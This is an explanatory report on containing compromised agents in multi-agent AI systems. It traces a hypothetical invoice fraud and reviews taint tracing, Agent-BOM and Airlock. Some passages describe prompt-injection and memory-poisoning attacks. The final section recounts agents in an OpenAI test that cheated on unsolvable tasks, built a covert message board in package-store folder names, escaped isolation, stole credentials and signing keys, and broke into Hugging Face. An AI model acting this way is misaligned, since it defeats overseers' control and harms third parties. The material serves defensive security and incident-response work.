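The supervisor is tainted from 10:04, and the invoice reader, the payer and the reporter become tainted as soon as they read their new assignments. The approver becomes tainted at 10:05, when it uses the result itself. One extra read raises the number of tainted agents from two to five, leaving only the vendor checker out of the count.

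Zhan and colleagues apply the time rule to data and to steps that share a conversation or memory, but not to delegation alone. A worker doesn't become tainted just because a tainted supervisor started its task. But a supervisor's model usually writes the text of each assignment, and the worker reads that text as data. If conventional code sends only a task number and a link to the file, the assignment can't contain anything the vendor checker wrote, though the code may still have chosen the wrong worker because of the checker.

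A suspect assignment may still be correct. The company can quickly check the 10:07 assignment, because invoice 1183 did arrive and the invoice reader is the agent that normally reads invoices. The 10:09 assignment contains an account number, so somebody has to compare that number with a source the vendor checker couldn't have changed.

### Clean but blocked

If the supervisor hasn't read the result, the situation at 10:15 looks like this.

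| Agent | Tainted? | Holds authority from the vendor checker? | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | No | No | Yes, it can't get new suppliers checked |
| Invoice reader | No | No | Yes, it needs a current list of names for its next batch |
| Approver | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payer | Yes | No | Yes, no new approvals are coming |
| Reporter | No | No | No, unless the company freezes the ledger |
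| Outside verification agent | No | Yes, a token until 11:40 | No |

The supervisor and the invoice reader are clean but blocked. Nobody has to investigate their earlier work, and they can continue as soon as the company gives them another source of supplier data. The approver and the payer would still be tainted even then.

To identify the blocked agents, the company needs a record, separate from the usage log, of what each agent requires and what it can use instead. The usage log shows that the invoice reader used the list of names at 09:50, but not whether it could have worked without the list. If the invoice reader can work from yesterday's list for a few hours, it isn't blocked yet.

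The company's own response can also block agents. Freezing the whole ledger would stop the reporter, although only one entry in it is tainted.

### A map of dependencies made in advance

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks keep a continuously updated map of their agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first agent's output or calls the first agent as a tool. When an agent fails a test, the system automatically blocks every agent reachable from it along the arrows.

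In a simulated example with 17 agents and 15 dependency arrows, the agent that coordinates trade execution fails, and the system blocks six others. Two depend on it directly and four through other agents. The remaining ten keep working, including three in the same top risk class as the failed agent.

One of the six sends alerts when trades approach their limits. It has two sources, and only one leads back to the failure. The system blocks the alerting agent anyway, because one bad source is enough. Each agent also gets a severity score, which rises by 15 points for a failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. The score can help responders decide where to look first but doesn't affect which agents the system blocks.

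Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the blocked agents are exactly those downstream of the failure. This follows almost directly from the rule. If an agent is blocked, an agent upstream of it must have failed or be blocked. If the upstream agent is blocked, the same reasoning applies to it. The map has no loops and a finite number of agents, so repeating this step must eventually lead to an agent that failed.

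The number six therefore comes from how the researchers drew the map and isn't evidence of how faults spread in practice. The simulation ran no language models. Its test for changes in the agents' reasoning flagged the failed agent and all six blocked ones. But the researchers had inserted an artificial change into exactly those seven, so the test couldn't show whether a blocked agent had used bad data.

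The map has no time rule, so it would block all four agents reachable from the vendor checker in the invoice system. That is sensible for stopping agents that might use the vendor checker's output next, since the reporter will read the ledger again tonight. But it is a poor way to decide whose past work needs checking. The map also doesn't separate tainted agents from blocked ones, because an arrow can mean using an output or calling a tool.

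Real systems often have loops. The supervisor gives the vendor checker a task, reads the result, then gives it another. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle this by adding a new copy of each looping agent to the map for every round, up to a fixed maximum. The supervisor before 10:04 and the supervisor after 10:04 would then be separate points, and only the later one would be downstream of the bad result. With six agents and at most 20 rounds, the map would have up to 120 points.

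### Agent-BOM

A map like this shows that one agent depends on another, but not how a particular piece of text led to a particular action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed graph designed to show this, called Agent-BOM after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts.

The graph has two layers. One contains what an agent has available, such as its model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The other records what happened during the work, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and their results. Arrows connect the layers, for example when a decision selects a tool or an action writes to memory. Other arrows represent messages and delegations between agents. Labels record details such as where a text came from, whether its sender was authenticated, and whether the user confirmed an action.

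An audit starts at a suspicious point, traces backward to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the whole path against a rule. The rule for insecure communication between agents is met when a message contains dangerous or altered content, the content doesn't match any legitimate earlier work by the sender, and the recipient used it in later actions. A recipient that ignored a bad message wouldn't meet the last condition, although a plain taint trace might include that recipient.

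Li and colleagues built Agent-BOM as an add-on for OpenClaw, a system whose agents can use files, memory and email and can message each other. They reproduced four attacks with GPT-5 as the model.

- In the first attack, an agent stored a command to delete its workspace in long-term memory as if it were a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieved the command and ran it.
- A weather tool from an outside developer secretly read sensitive files and sent their contents to an external address.
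- An attacker changed the goal that a planning agent sent to one of two workers, and that worker passed the changed task on to the other.
- A malicious agent sent another agent an instruction to send emails without asking the user. The recipient stored it as the user's preference and later obeyed.

Agent-BOM reconstructed the path from source to damage in all four cases. The long-term memory attack is the most useful test for dormant compromises because the graph connected two sessions that would look unrelated in separate logs. But the researchers chose the attacks and wrote the rules themselves, and they report no harmless runs, so the study doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

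The steps labelled "reasoning" are also not fully reliable. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The approver may have relied on the vendor checker's result even if its reasoning never mentions the checker. The record that the approver received the result is stronger evidence than the lack of any mention in its reasoning.

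### Why a trace includes too many agents

A log can show what an agent received but usually not what influenced it. Zhan and colleagues' system treats an agent as having used everything it was given, unless the agent declares otherwise. If the approver received the vendor checker's result along with 20 purchase orders but relied only on the orders, the trace would still mark the approver as tainted.

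The researchers saw the effect of this when three coding agents revised a document together using a shared message board. Three times, a slow copy of the document store gave a reviewer an outdated version. As a result, the system marked 11 of the 22 entries on the board as tainted, though that count doesn't measure how many were actually wrong.

Repair work causes a similar problem. An agent has to read a bad entry to correct it, and under the time rule this taints both the agent and its correction. In the same case study, the system recalculated its response 23 times while the agents made repairs. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting someone declare a repaired item clean, but their prototype doesn't support this.

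You could reduce the overcounting by letting agents declare which inputs they used, but a compromised agent could give a false list, and an uncompromised one might be unable to identify them. Giving each agent less to read is safer. If the approver starts a new session for every invoice and receives only that invoice's records, a bad result for invoice 1182 can't affect its decision on invoice 1183 through the conversation.

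### Why a trace misses agents

A trace can follow only recorded channels. Zhan and colleagues' system covers messages, files and actions that pass through its software. If the company doesn't log reads of the shared ledger, the trace will still list the reporter as clean after the reporter has read the approver's entry and written the evening summary. The same happens if two agents share a folder that the log doesn't cover, or if an employee copies a result from one agent's window into another's.

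Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing records can make Agent-BOM underestimate the damage. Responders should therefore list an agent as "unknown", not "clean", if the log has a gap in any channel through which it could have received the result.

Choosing the wrong start time can be just as serious. The table applies the time rule to the same events under three assumptions about when the attacker took control.

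| Assumed start | Tainted agents |
|---|---|
| 09:45 | Invoice reader, approver, payer |
| 10:00 | Approver, payer |
| 10:07 | None |

If responders use 10:07 as the start time, the approver's use of the result at 10:05 looks harmless, and nobody investigates the €4,800 payment. The time of the alert is a particularly bad choice because it shows only when the detector fired. Responders should instead find out when an independent record last confirmed the vendor checker's work, whether the checker's prompt, tools or memory changed after that, and when the checker first read the suspicious text.

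If a compromise was dormant, its earliest plausible start may be weeks ago, and a trace from then could include nearly every agent. Responders can run one trace from that time to list all the agents to check, and a second from their best estimate of the start time to see which of those to check first. On either list, agents that made payments or took other actions that are hard to reverse should go at the top.

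Differences between clocks can cause smaller errors. If two machines' clocks can be 30 seconds apart, a use recorded at 09:59:45 may have happened after 10:00. Responders should treat it as tainted unless another record shows that it happened before 10:00.

### What to record before an incident

Most of this information can't be recovered afterwards, so the company has to collect it while everything is working.

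| Record | What responders need it for |
|---|---|
| Every read, with the reader, the version and the time | Applying the time rule |
| Every write, with the author and a fingerprint of the content | Separating results from before and after the attack |
| Messages, with sender, recipient, task and parent task | Following the result from agent to agent |
| Reads and writes of shared and long-term memory | Connecting sessions that may be weeks apart |
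| Tokens and delegations, with holder, scope and expiry | Listing passed-on authority |
| Each agent's required sources and alternatives | Listing blocked agents |
| Changes to prompts, models and tools | Choosing the start time |
| The result of each action, such as a bank's confirmation | Finding completed effects |

OpenAI's minimum list covers much of this. It includes the person or system that started the work, the agent, the task, the relevant context, the tool action and its destination, approvals, and the result. It doesn't separately require a record of every read, so a company could follow the list and still not know whether the reporter read the ledger at 10:02 or 10:07. Narayanan and Nagaraj would record a fingerprint of the input, the tools' replies and the output each time an agent runs. They recommend a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and say banks typically keep such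 records for seven years.

The software that carries messages and controls access to data should write the log, not the agents. The log doesn't need the full text of every message. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions while limiting sensitive content. A fingerprint of the message is enough to show that the approver read the same version that the vendor checker wrote.

A company can test its records without waiting for an attack by choosing an ordinary payment from last week and asking the security team to list every agent that read the data behind it, and when. If the list ends at the ledger, the team has found a channel it needs to start logging.

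## How can the damage be contained without stopping healthy work?

When the company quarantines the vendor checker at 10:15, it has to stop the agent so that the agent's model makes no further decisions. It also has to revoke the agent's authority so that services no longer accept its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because neither accomplishes the other.

Suppose that at 10:15 the outside verification agent still has its token for the supplier database and is working on a child task from the vendor checker, to verify 30 more accounts. Suppose also that the vendor checker's result for invoice 1184 is waiting in the supervisor's message queue, and that the payer has scheduled the €4,800 transfer for invoice 1182 with the bank for 16:00.

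| Under way at 10:15 | After only stopping the vendor checker | After only revoking its credential | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor checker's own work | Ends | Steps that don't need the credential continue | Doing both |
| The outside agent's token | Works until 11:40 | May work until 11:40, because it is a separate token | Revoking that token too |
| The child task | Continues | Continues | Cancelling it with the outside agent |
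| The queued result | The supervisor reads it | The supervisor reads it | Holding the message in the queue |
| The scheduled transfer | The bank sends the money | The bank sends the money | Cancelling it with the bank before 16:00 |

Even doing both stops only the vendor checker's work, and the other four can all continue. If the company has a credential broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens to agents, telling it to stop issuing tokens doesn't help with the outside agent's token either. OpenAI points out that tokens already issued stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them.

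### Isolating one agent quickly

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* gives three steps for isolating an agent that runs on Amazon's cloud.

1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a rule to the agent's role that denies every request. The role itself stays in place for investigators to examine.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a fallback.

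AWS wants software to do this within minutes of a serious alert, because a compromised agent could otherwise keep working for hours until a person responds. AWS also warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, since the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions.

Copying the agent's memory first protects the evidence but gives the agent more time to act. For an agent that can move money, a safer order would be to pause it and hold its outgoing actions, then copy its memory, then revoke its credentials. Pausing keeps the memory intact, while ending the program could erase it.

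The fallback relies on a circuit breaker, software that stops sending work to a failed component and sends it elsewhere. In the invoice system, the supervisor could queue new invoices for an employee to check. A fallback that skipped the vendor check would keep invoices moving but remove the protection the vendor checker provided.

The three steps help the agents that are blocked without the vendor checker, but they don't include a search for agents that have already used its results. So the approver and the payer would keep working, and the bank would send the €4,800 at 16:00.

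### How Airlock finds and stops tainted work

Airlock, the containment system that Zhan and colleagues built, does search for those agents. It works in four steps.

1. **Mediation.** Every machine runs a trusted program that carries the agents' messages and actions. The agents hold no credentials for devices or for the message system, so they have to go through this program. It checks each agent's permissions and logs what the agent reads, sends and does.
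2. **Tracing.** The trusted programs send their logs to a central controller, which builds a provenance graph. When an alert names a bad output, the controller follows it forward with the time rule to find the tainted work.
3. **Containment.** The controller sends commands to the machines where the tainted work is running. It can pause a task, hold everything the task sends, or hold a single message or scheduled action, and it can release all of these later. It can also permanently revoke a permission or a credential, or block a credential from reaching a particular target.
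4. **A final check.** Just before an action takes effect, the trusted program checks again for a hold or revocation. It uses the same lock for this check as for incoming commands, so a command can't arrive unnoticed between the check and the action.

By default, Airlock uses full quarantine, which pauses every tainted task, stops it from sending anything, and holds all tainted data and pending actions. In the invoice system, it would pause the approver's and payer's work on invoice 1182 and hold the approver's ledger entry, while the invoice reader and the reporter continued. It could also hold the scheduled transfer if the order was still waiting in the company's own software. Once the bank has accepted the order, someone has to cancel it at the bank.

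### The minimum cut

Full quarantine also stops tainted work that couldn't have done any serious harm. Instead, the operator can list protected actions, which tainted work must never cause. Each switch has an estimate of how much healthy work it would stop, and Airlock looks for the set of switches with the lowest total that blocks every route from the tainted work to a protected action.

Suppose the company has a second payer for transfers in dollars. The tainted approver has just sent both payers a batch of approvals that neither has read yet. The protected actions are bank transfers.

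```
                      +--> euro payer ----[B]-----> euro transfers
approver --[A]--> batch
                      +--> dollar payer --[C, D]--> dollar transfers
```

The letters mark the four switches that could break these routes. The costs and times below are made up.

| Switch | Cost | In force after | Has to act within | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hold the batch | 4 | 0.45 s | 0.6 s | Yes |
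| B: hold the euro transfers | 2 | 1.05 s | 5 s | Yes |
| C: hold the dollar transfers | 1 | 1.05 s | 0.8 s | No |
| D: pause the dollar payer | 6 | 0.45 s | 0.8 s | Yes |

If all the switches worked instantly, the controller would choose B and C, for a total cost of 3. But a dollar transfer could go out after 0.8 seconds, and C wouldn't take effect until 1.05 seconds, so the controller rules out C. That leaves A, at a cost of 4, or B and D, at a cost of 8. The controller chooses A and holds the batch.

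In general, a switch counts against an action only if:

current time + planning allowance + delay at that machine < earliest time the action could happen

Zhan and colleagues set the planning allowance to 0.05 seconds and the usual delay to 0.4 seconds. When they added a four-second delay to the commands, a version that ignored deadlines let a tainted action through in one of 12 runs, while the version with deadlines let none through.

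To find the least disruptive set of switches, the controller treats the graph as a network of pipes, where each pipe's capacity is the disruption its switch would cause. The largest possible flow from the tainted work to the protected actions equals the smallest total capacity that must be cut to separate them, and standard algorithms find that cut quickly. This works when the switches at each agent nest inside one another. For example, pausing a task also blocks everything that revoking one of its permissions would block. A credential shared by several agents breaks the nesting and can make the problem very hard to solve, so the controller then uses slower exact methods.

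The agents keep working while the commands are on their way, so a cut can be out of date before it takes effect. Airlock therefore first applies the cut and labels everything the tainted work could still reach, so that new messages and actions from there are held. If time is short, it adds wider temporary holds. It recalculates the cut and releases the holds it no longer needs only after every machine has confirmed its commands and the controller has read that machine's log up to the confirmation.

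Zhan and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, no tainted work can cause a protected action after that point. The proof doesn't cover actions that take effect earlier. In their main tests, the median time to reach that point was 0.18 seconds.

### The smart-home test

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a smart-home service with three agents. A planner writes a schedule for the devices, an assistant answers users' questions and controls a desk lamp, and an automation agent controls two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule, and the entry reached the assistant's memory and tainted all its later work. A late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users, by which time a median of seven tainted lamp commands had gone through.

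The table shows the average results after the late alert, over five runs for each method. "Independent commands" are the automation agent's.

| Response | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers to users | Independent commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the source's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the source's future links (G-Safeguard) | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
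| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock: minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output or cutting its links came too late, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Both versions of Airlock stopped the lamp commands without affecting the automation agent. Stopping the planner's team, which shut down the assistant, had the same result. Full quarantine did no better on any measure in the table.

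The minimum cut kept the assistant running, but none of the assistant's answers were correct. The cut didn't block them because the researchers hadn't listed answers as protected actions. In a company, such answers could still do damage. Even if the payer can't send money, a tainted assistant could tell an employee that the supplier has a new account, and the employee may make the payment by hand.

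When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest method, rejecting the planner's output, did best. It prevented every tainted lamp command and kept all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock also prevented the lamp commands but averaged only nine correct answers, because they blocked the schedule in time in one run out of five. The minimum cut's poor result came partly from how the researchers had valued tainted answers, since it blocked the schedule in all 120 runs of a simulation that gave those answers no value.

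The minimum cut was more useful in a second test, in which agents built on six combinations of language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby. One calendar booking was wrong. Without containment, the agents sent wrong lamp commands and announcements in every combination. Neither version of Airlock let any through after the alert. When the planner had read the wrong booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly, because only one question concerned the affected room.

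### Is the minimum cut worth the trouble?

Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the existing controls in A2A and LangGraph, on the same workflows and faults. The last column shows how much of the healthy work at risk the agents finished without redoing it.

| Response | Runs with no tainted action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
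| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint also let the healthy work finish eventually, but it repeated 25 outside actions. In the invoice system, repeated actions could pay suppliers twice unless the payer recognises the idempotency keys.

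These results are good evidence for tracing the fault before deciding what to stop. The evidence for choosing the minimum cut over full quarantine is weaker. In direct comparisons on the same workflows, the difference in healthy work kept was small and could have been due to chance. The minimum cut did clearly better when every tainted agent kept starting new tasks and taking extra actions, keeping all the healthy work in all 10 runs, compared with 54% for full quarantine. But in 1,860 simulated comparisons with spreading faults, it kept slightly less healthy work than full quarantine and prevented harm slightly more often.

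A much simpler rule is to hold only the protected actions of tainted agents. In simulations where the fault didn't keep spreading, this rule contained the damage as well as the minimum cut in 839 of 840 runs. When the fault did keep spreading, the rule's containment rate was 5.3 percentage points lower, because tainted agents kept working and tainted others. A company with six agents and a fixed workflow could reasonably start with this rule or full quarantine.

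### When containment fails

**The alert must include the correct source.** In most of the tests, the researchers gave Airlock the true source. If the company identifies the vendor checker as the source when the false account number came from the invoice reader, Airlock will contain the wrong work, and its guarantee won't apply to the rest of the work.

**All traffic has to go through the trusted programs.** Airlock couldn't pause the outside verification agent because it runs on another firm's computers. Airlock could stop that agent from using its token only if every query to the supplier database passed through the company's own gateway.

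**The fault must not adapt to Airlock.** The researchers include prompt injection in the faults they cover but exclude attackers who target the containment system or try to evade it. An attacker who knew how Airlock works could do damage through actions that nobody had listed as protected, such as the assistant's answers. They could also plant a harmless-looking instruction in a file that every agent reads. Once somebody reported the file, full quarantine would stop the whole company.

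**Containment depends on log entries reaching the controller promptly.** In a stress test with 63 agents, the central controller received log entries about a minute late or more, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one tainted action after the alert. The controller detected that it was missing information, and it never declared the damage contained or released any holds during the runs. But it couldn't stop actions whose log entries hadn't arrived. Zhan and colleagues put the limit of their prototype at roughly ten agents on three machines.

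The logging also slows handoffs between agents, which take 0.17 to 0.84 seconds each, compared with at most 0.05 seconds under A2A. This made little difference to complete workflows, which took between 8.5% less and 8.5% more time than under A2A.

### A wide stop or a narrow one?

OpenAI advises companies to revoke the narrowest authority that the incident affects, so that useful work can continue. Following this advice requires knowing what the incident affects, but at 10:15 the company may know only that a detector has flagged the vendor checker.

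Stopping every payment prevents the theft even if responders have misjudged how far the compromise spread, for example because the attacker arrived earlier than they think or a result travelled through a folder that nobody logs. It's also quicker, because nobody has to finish a trace first. The longer the company spends deciding which payments are safe, the more fraudulent ones may go out.

A narrow stop avoids harming the company and its suppliers when the alert is wrong or the damage is small. A detector that raises 1,000 false alarms a day would trigger an automatic wide stop about every 86 seconds. An attacker could also cause wide stops by sending invoices that look suspicious. Employees who have seen several unnecessary shutdowns may hesitate to order the next one.

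The choice between holding all payments and holding only the tainted ones depends partly on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that holding all payments for two hours costs the company €3,000 in late fees and staff time, while holding only the tainted ones costs €500. If the narrower stop could miss a route that let the attacker steal €200,000, the wider stop would be worth the extra €2,500 if the chance of missing such a route exceeded 1.25% (€2,500 ÷ €200,000). If the attacker could steal at most €20,000, the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

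| Condition | Favours |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows when or where the compromise began | Wide |
| The logs have gaps, or agents can communicate outside them | Wide |
| An attacker is actively responding to the company's measures | Wide |
| The next harmful action is seconds away and can't be reversed | Wide |
| The origin is confirmed and the logs are complete | Narrow |
| Stopping is itself dangerous, as with agents that run medical or heating equipment | Narrow |
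| The detector often raises false alarms | Narrow, until somebody confirms the alert |

For the invoice system, the best first response to a credible alert is to hold all outgoing payments while letting the agents continue to read and check invoices. A payment can usually wait two hours, but the company may never recover money sent to a thief. Responders can then release each payment once the trace shows it doesn't depend on the vendor checker. The same approach failed in the smart-home test because blocking all device commands also stopped the automation agent, whose commands couldn't wait.

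OpenAI would let software take only limited containment measures that people have approved in advance, and would leave serious or unclear incidents to people. The company could therefore let its software isolate a flagged agent or hold payments for 15 minutes, but require a person to extend the hold or shut down the whole system.

### What CoSAI's framework leaves out

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives more general guidance in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), whose recommended containment measures vary with the kind of AI system. For an agent, it recommends disabling tools, strengthening authorisation and checking that the agent has no more access than it needs. For a model with memory, it recommends resetting the memory, isolating the session and clearing the conversation history.

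One of the framework's sample playbooks covers prompt injection, where the response depends on how the injected text got in. If a user typed it, responders suspend the user's session. If it came from a web page or document, they filter that material more strictly. If it was in the agent's own instructions, they take the agent offline.

None of the framework's five system designs has agents that delegate to one another. The framework doesn't explain how to revoke authority that an agent has passed on, or how to find the other agents that used a bad result. In its playbook for false memories, responders isolate the session, delete or relabel the bad records, and log the incident. A company that followed this playbook for the vendor checker would clean the checker's memory but leave the approver's decision and the scheduled transfer in place.

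The framework is still useful for cleaning and testing an individual agent, so the company can use it for that part of the restoration.

### Restoring credentials and memory

The replacement vendor checker should get a new identity, with new keys and a new role. The old role keeps its rule that denies every request, and the company removes the old public key from the list that other agents use. It also has to revoke every token that came from the old agent, including any that the outside agent exchanged for new ones.

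The company has to decide separately whether to replace the approver's signing key. If the approver only used a false account number, the key is still safe, although the approvals based on that number aren't. If the attacker could have copied the key, the company has to replace it. Rejecting approvals dated after the attack wouldn't be enough, because an attacker with the key can backdate new ones. Of the approvals signed with the old key, the payer should accept only those already in an independent log.

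CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, and the company should at least make them before it cleans anything. It can then restore the vendor checker's memory to its state before the earliest plausible start of the attack and add back later records that somebody has verified. This loses more legitimate information than deleting suspicious entries one by one, but it is less likely to leave a dormant instruction behind.

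The approver and the payer need new sessions, and so does the supervisor if it read the false result. Somebody also has to withdraw the approver's ledger entry before the reporter reads it in the evening.

Airlock blocks outside actions but doesn't clean the agents' memory, so the assistant kept giving wrong answers after the late alert.

### Which messages should the company discard?

The company should keep held messages as evidence but not simply release them. The payer rejects messages more than 300 seconds old, so after a two-hour hold it would reject even the legitimate ones.

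| Held message | What to do |
|---|---|
| A payment order that doesn't depend on tainted data | Issue a new order with a new time and nonce but the same idempotency key |
| The vendor checker's result from 09:55 | Use it if its fingerprint shows that nobody has changed it |
| The vendor checker's result for invoice 1184 | Discard it and check the supplier again |
| The payment order for invoice 1182 | Cancel it and start again with a new approval |

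The payer's records link the idempotency key for invoice 1182 to the attacker's account number, so the payer will refuse a corrected order with the same key. An employee first has to confirm with the bank that it hasn't sent the money and has cancelled the transfer. The employee can then close the old key, and the supervisor's software can then create a new one for the correct payment. If the software created a new key without this check, the company could pay both the attacker and the supplier.

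### Damage that can't be undone

If the bank has already sent the €4,800, the company should ask it to recall the money now, without waiting for the investigation to finish. The supplier still needs to be paid, using an account number that somebody has confirmed by phone.

The company can't take back stolen information. If the vendor checker copied the suppliers' bank details to an outside address, revoking its access only prevents further copying. The company still has to warn the suppliers, who may receive convincing false invoices for months, and ask its lawyers which authorities it must notify. CoSAI notes that reporting duties and deadlines vary by country and industry.

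### Checks before an agent returns

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before restoring service. For the vendor checker, the company can run the malicious invoice or file many times through an isolated copy of the system with a dummy payer. If the attack fails in all of 10 runs, its success rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. About 300 runs without a success would lower that upper limit to 1%.

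The company should restart each agent only after the agents it depends on. The vendor checker comes first, and an employee compares its results with the company's payment history. The approver follows once it has a reliable source. The payer is the last to regain its permission to send money, at first only in small amounts to accounts the company has paid before. CoSAI similarly recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and approval from the company's leadership at important steps.

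AWS recommends that more than one person authorise an agent's return, so that nobody brings it back too early under pressure to clear a backlog. For the vendor checker, one could come from the security team and another from finance. They should see the test results, the list of revoked tokens and the list of agents whose work nobody has checked yet.

AWS also recommends quarterly tests of the isolation steps, the fallbacks and the copying of evidence. The company could quarantine a healthy vendor checker on a quiet morning, measure how long the outside agent's token keeps working, and see whether the payer can still send money.

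## What did the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about containment?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had compromised the agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service, and about 700 joined the attack.

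Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anybody knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reconstructs what the agents did from their transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

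### A message board in a package store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own closed environment, but all the agents could download software packages from the same internal store, a product called Artifactory.

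Some of the tasks may be impossible, since 198 of the 898 have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in the store. One of them found that it could create folders there and asked for help in a folder's name. Other agents replied in folder names too. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on this message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

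The agents also used flaws in the store to reach the public internet. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials there and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Three alerts

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three times, twice before the break-in and once after it.

| Alert | What set it off | What responders did | What continued |
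|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym agents using an earlier message board | The test, the board and the agents' control of the store |
| 5 July | The store had gone down under heavy traffic from agents | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new one | The same test, from 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests | Stopped the test and began rebuilding the affected systems | One more version of the model, until 29 July |

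Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some of these signs as missed and others as not acted on. The first alert was among those not acted on. The responders had found the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

After the second alert, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They removed the credential that many agents had shared, blocked the flaw that had allowed this access, and restricted the requests agents could make. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. The new store contained none of the old messages, but agents could still create folders in it.

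The new store came online early on 6 July, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new board.

Wiping the store erased the messages but may have left part of the cause in place. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using the earlier board, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more likely to think of using a message board, so the model may have been inclined to start another one after the wipe.

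OpenAI's monitoring didn't end the attack either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect some outside process killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the requests contained real attack code. The staff used an open model on their own computers instead, and they advise other companies to have one ready.

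### Five and a half hours

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and broke out of a container to take control of the machine it ran on.

On 13 July, agents stole the key the store uses to sign its access tokens. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found the stolen key material in the store's cache and used it to give themselves administrator access. Revoking individual tokens or deleting accounts can't stop this, because anyone with the signing key can make new tokens. Responders have to replace the key and search for copies of it everywhere the agents had write access.

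On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, which helped the companies realize that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and later removed the store from the research environment.

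By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. One version was still running, and they found and stopped it six days later. It had little traffic, so a search for busy agents could easily have missed it.

### Would authentication have helped?

Wijk and colleagues describe one clear case of impersonation on the board, and it was an accident. An agent confused two names, posted as somebody else and triggered an unwanted action. Anyone could post under any name, so agents began to sign important messages. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

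Signatures wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because most of the messages came from the agents named as their senders, and the recipients were inclined to cooperate. If anything, signing helped the agents coordinate better.

Individual logins to the store would have been more useful to the responders than the one credential that many agents shared, because the responders couldn't tell those agents apart in the login records. With separate credentials, the store could have logged which agent created and read each folder. The agents would still have got in, since they all had a legitimate reason to download packages.

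Permission was the more important control. An agent that only downloads packages doesn't need permission to create folders. But removing that permission would have closed only one channel, because agents also requested web pages with made-up names. The store saved those names in its cache, where other agents could read them, so even a failed download could carry a message.

### Would a map of delegations have shown the channel?

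OpenAI launched tens of thousands of separate agents, each with its own task. A map of declared delegations would have shown no connections between them, and software that checks handoffs against a plan would have had no handoffs to check. If the map had also included shared services, it would have shown that the agents could all reach the store, but not that they were using it to communicate.

The agents were still delegating work to each other. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. OpenAI's systems did not record these assignments as delegations, and nobody had set a scope for them.

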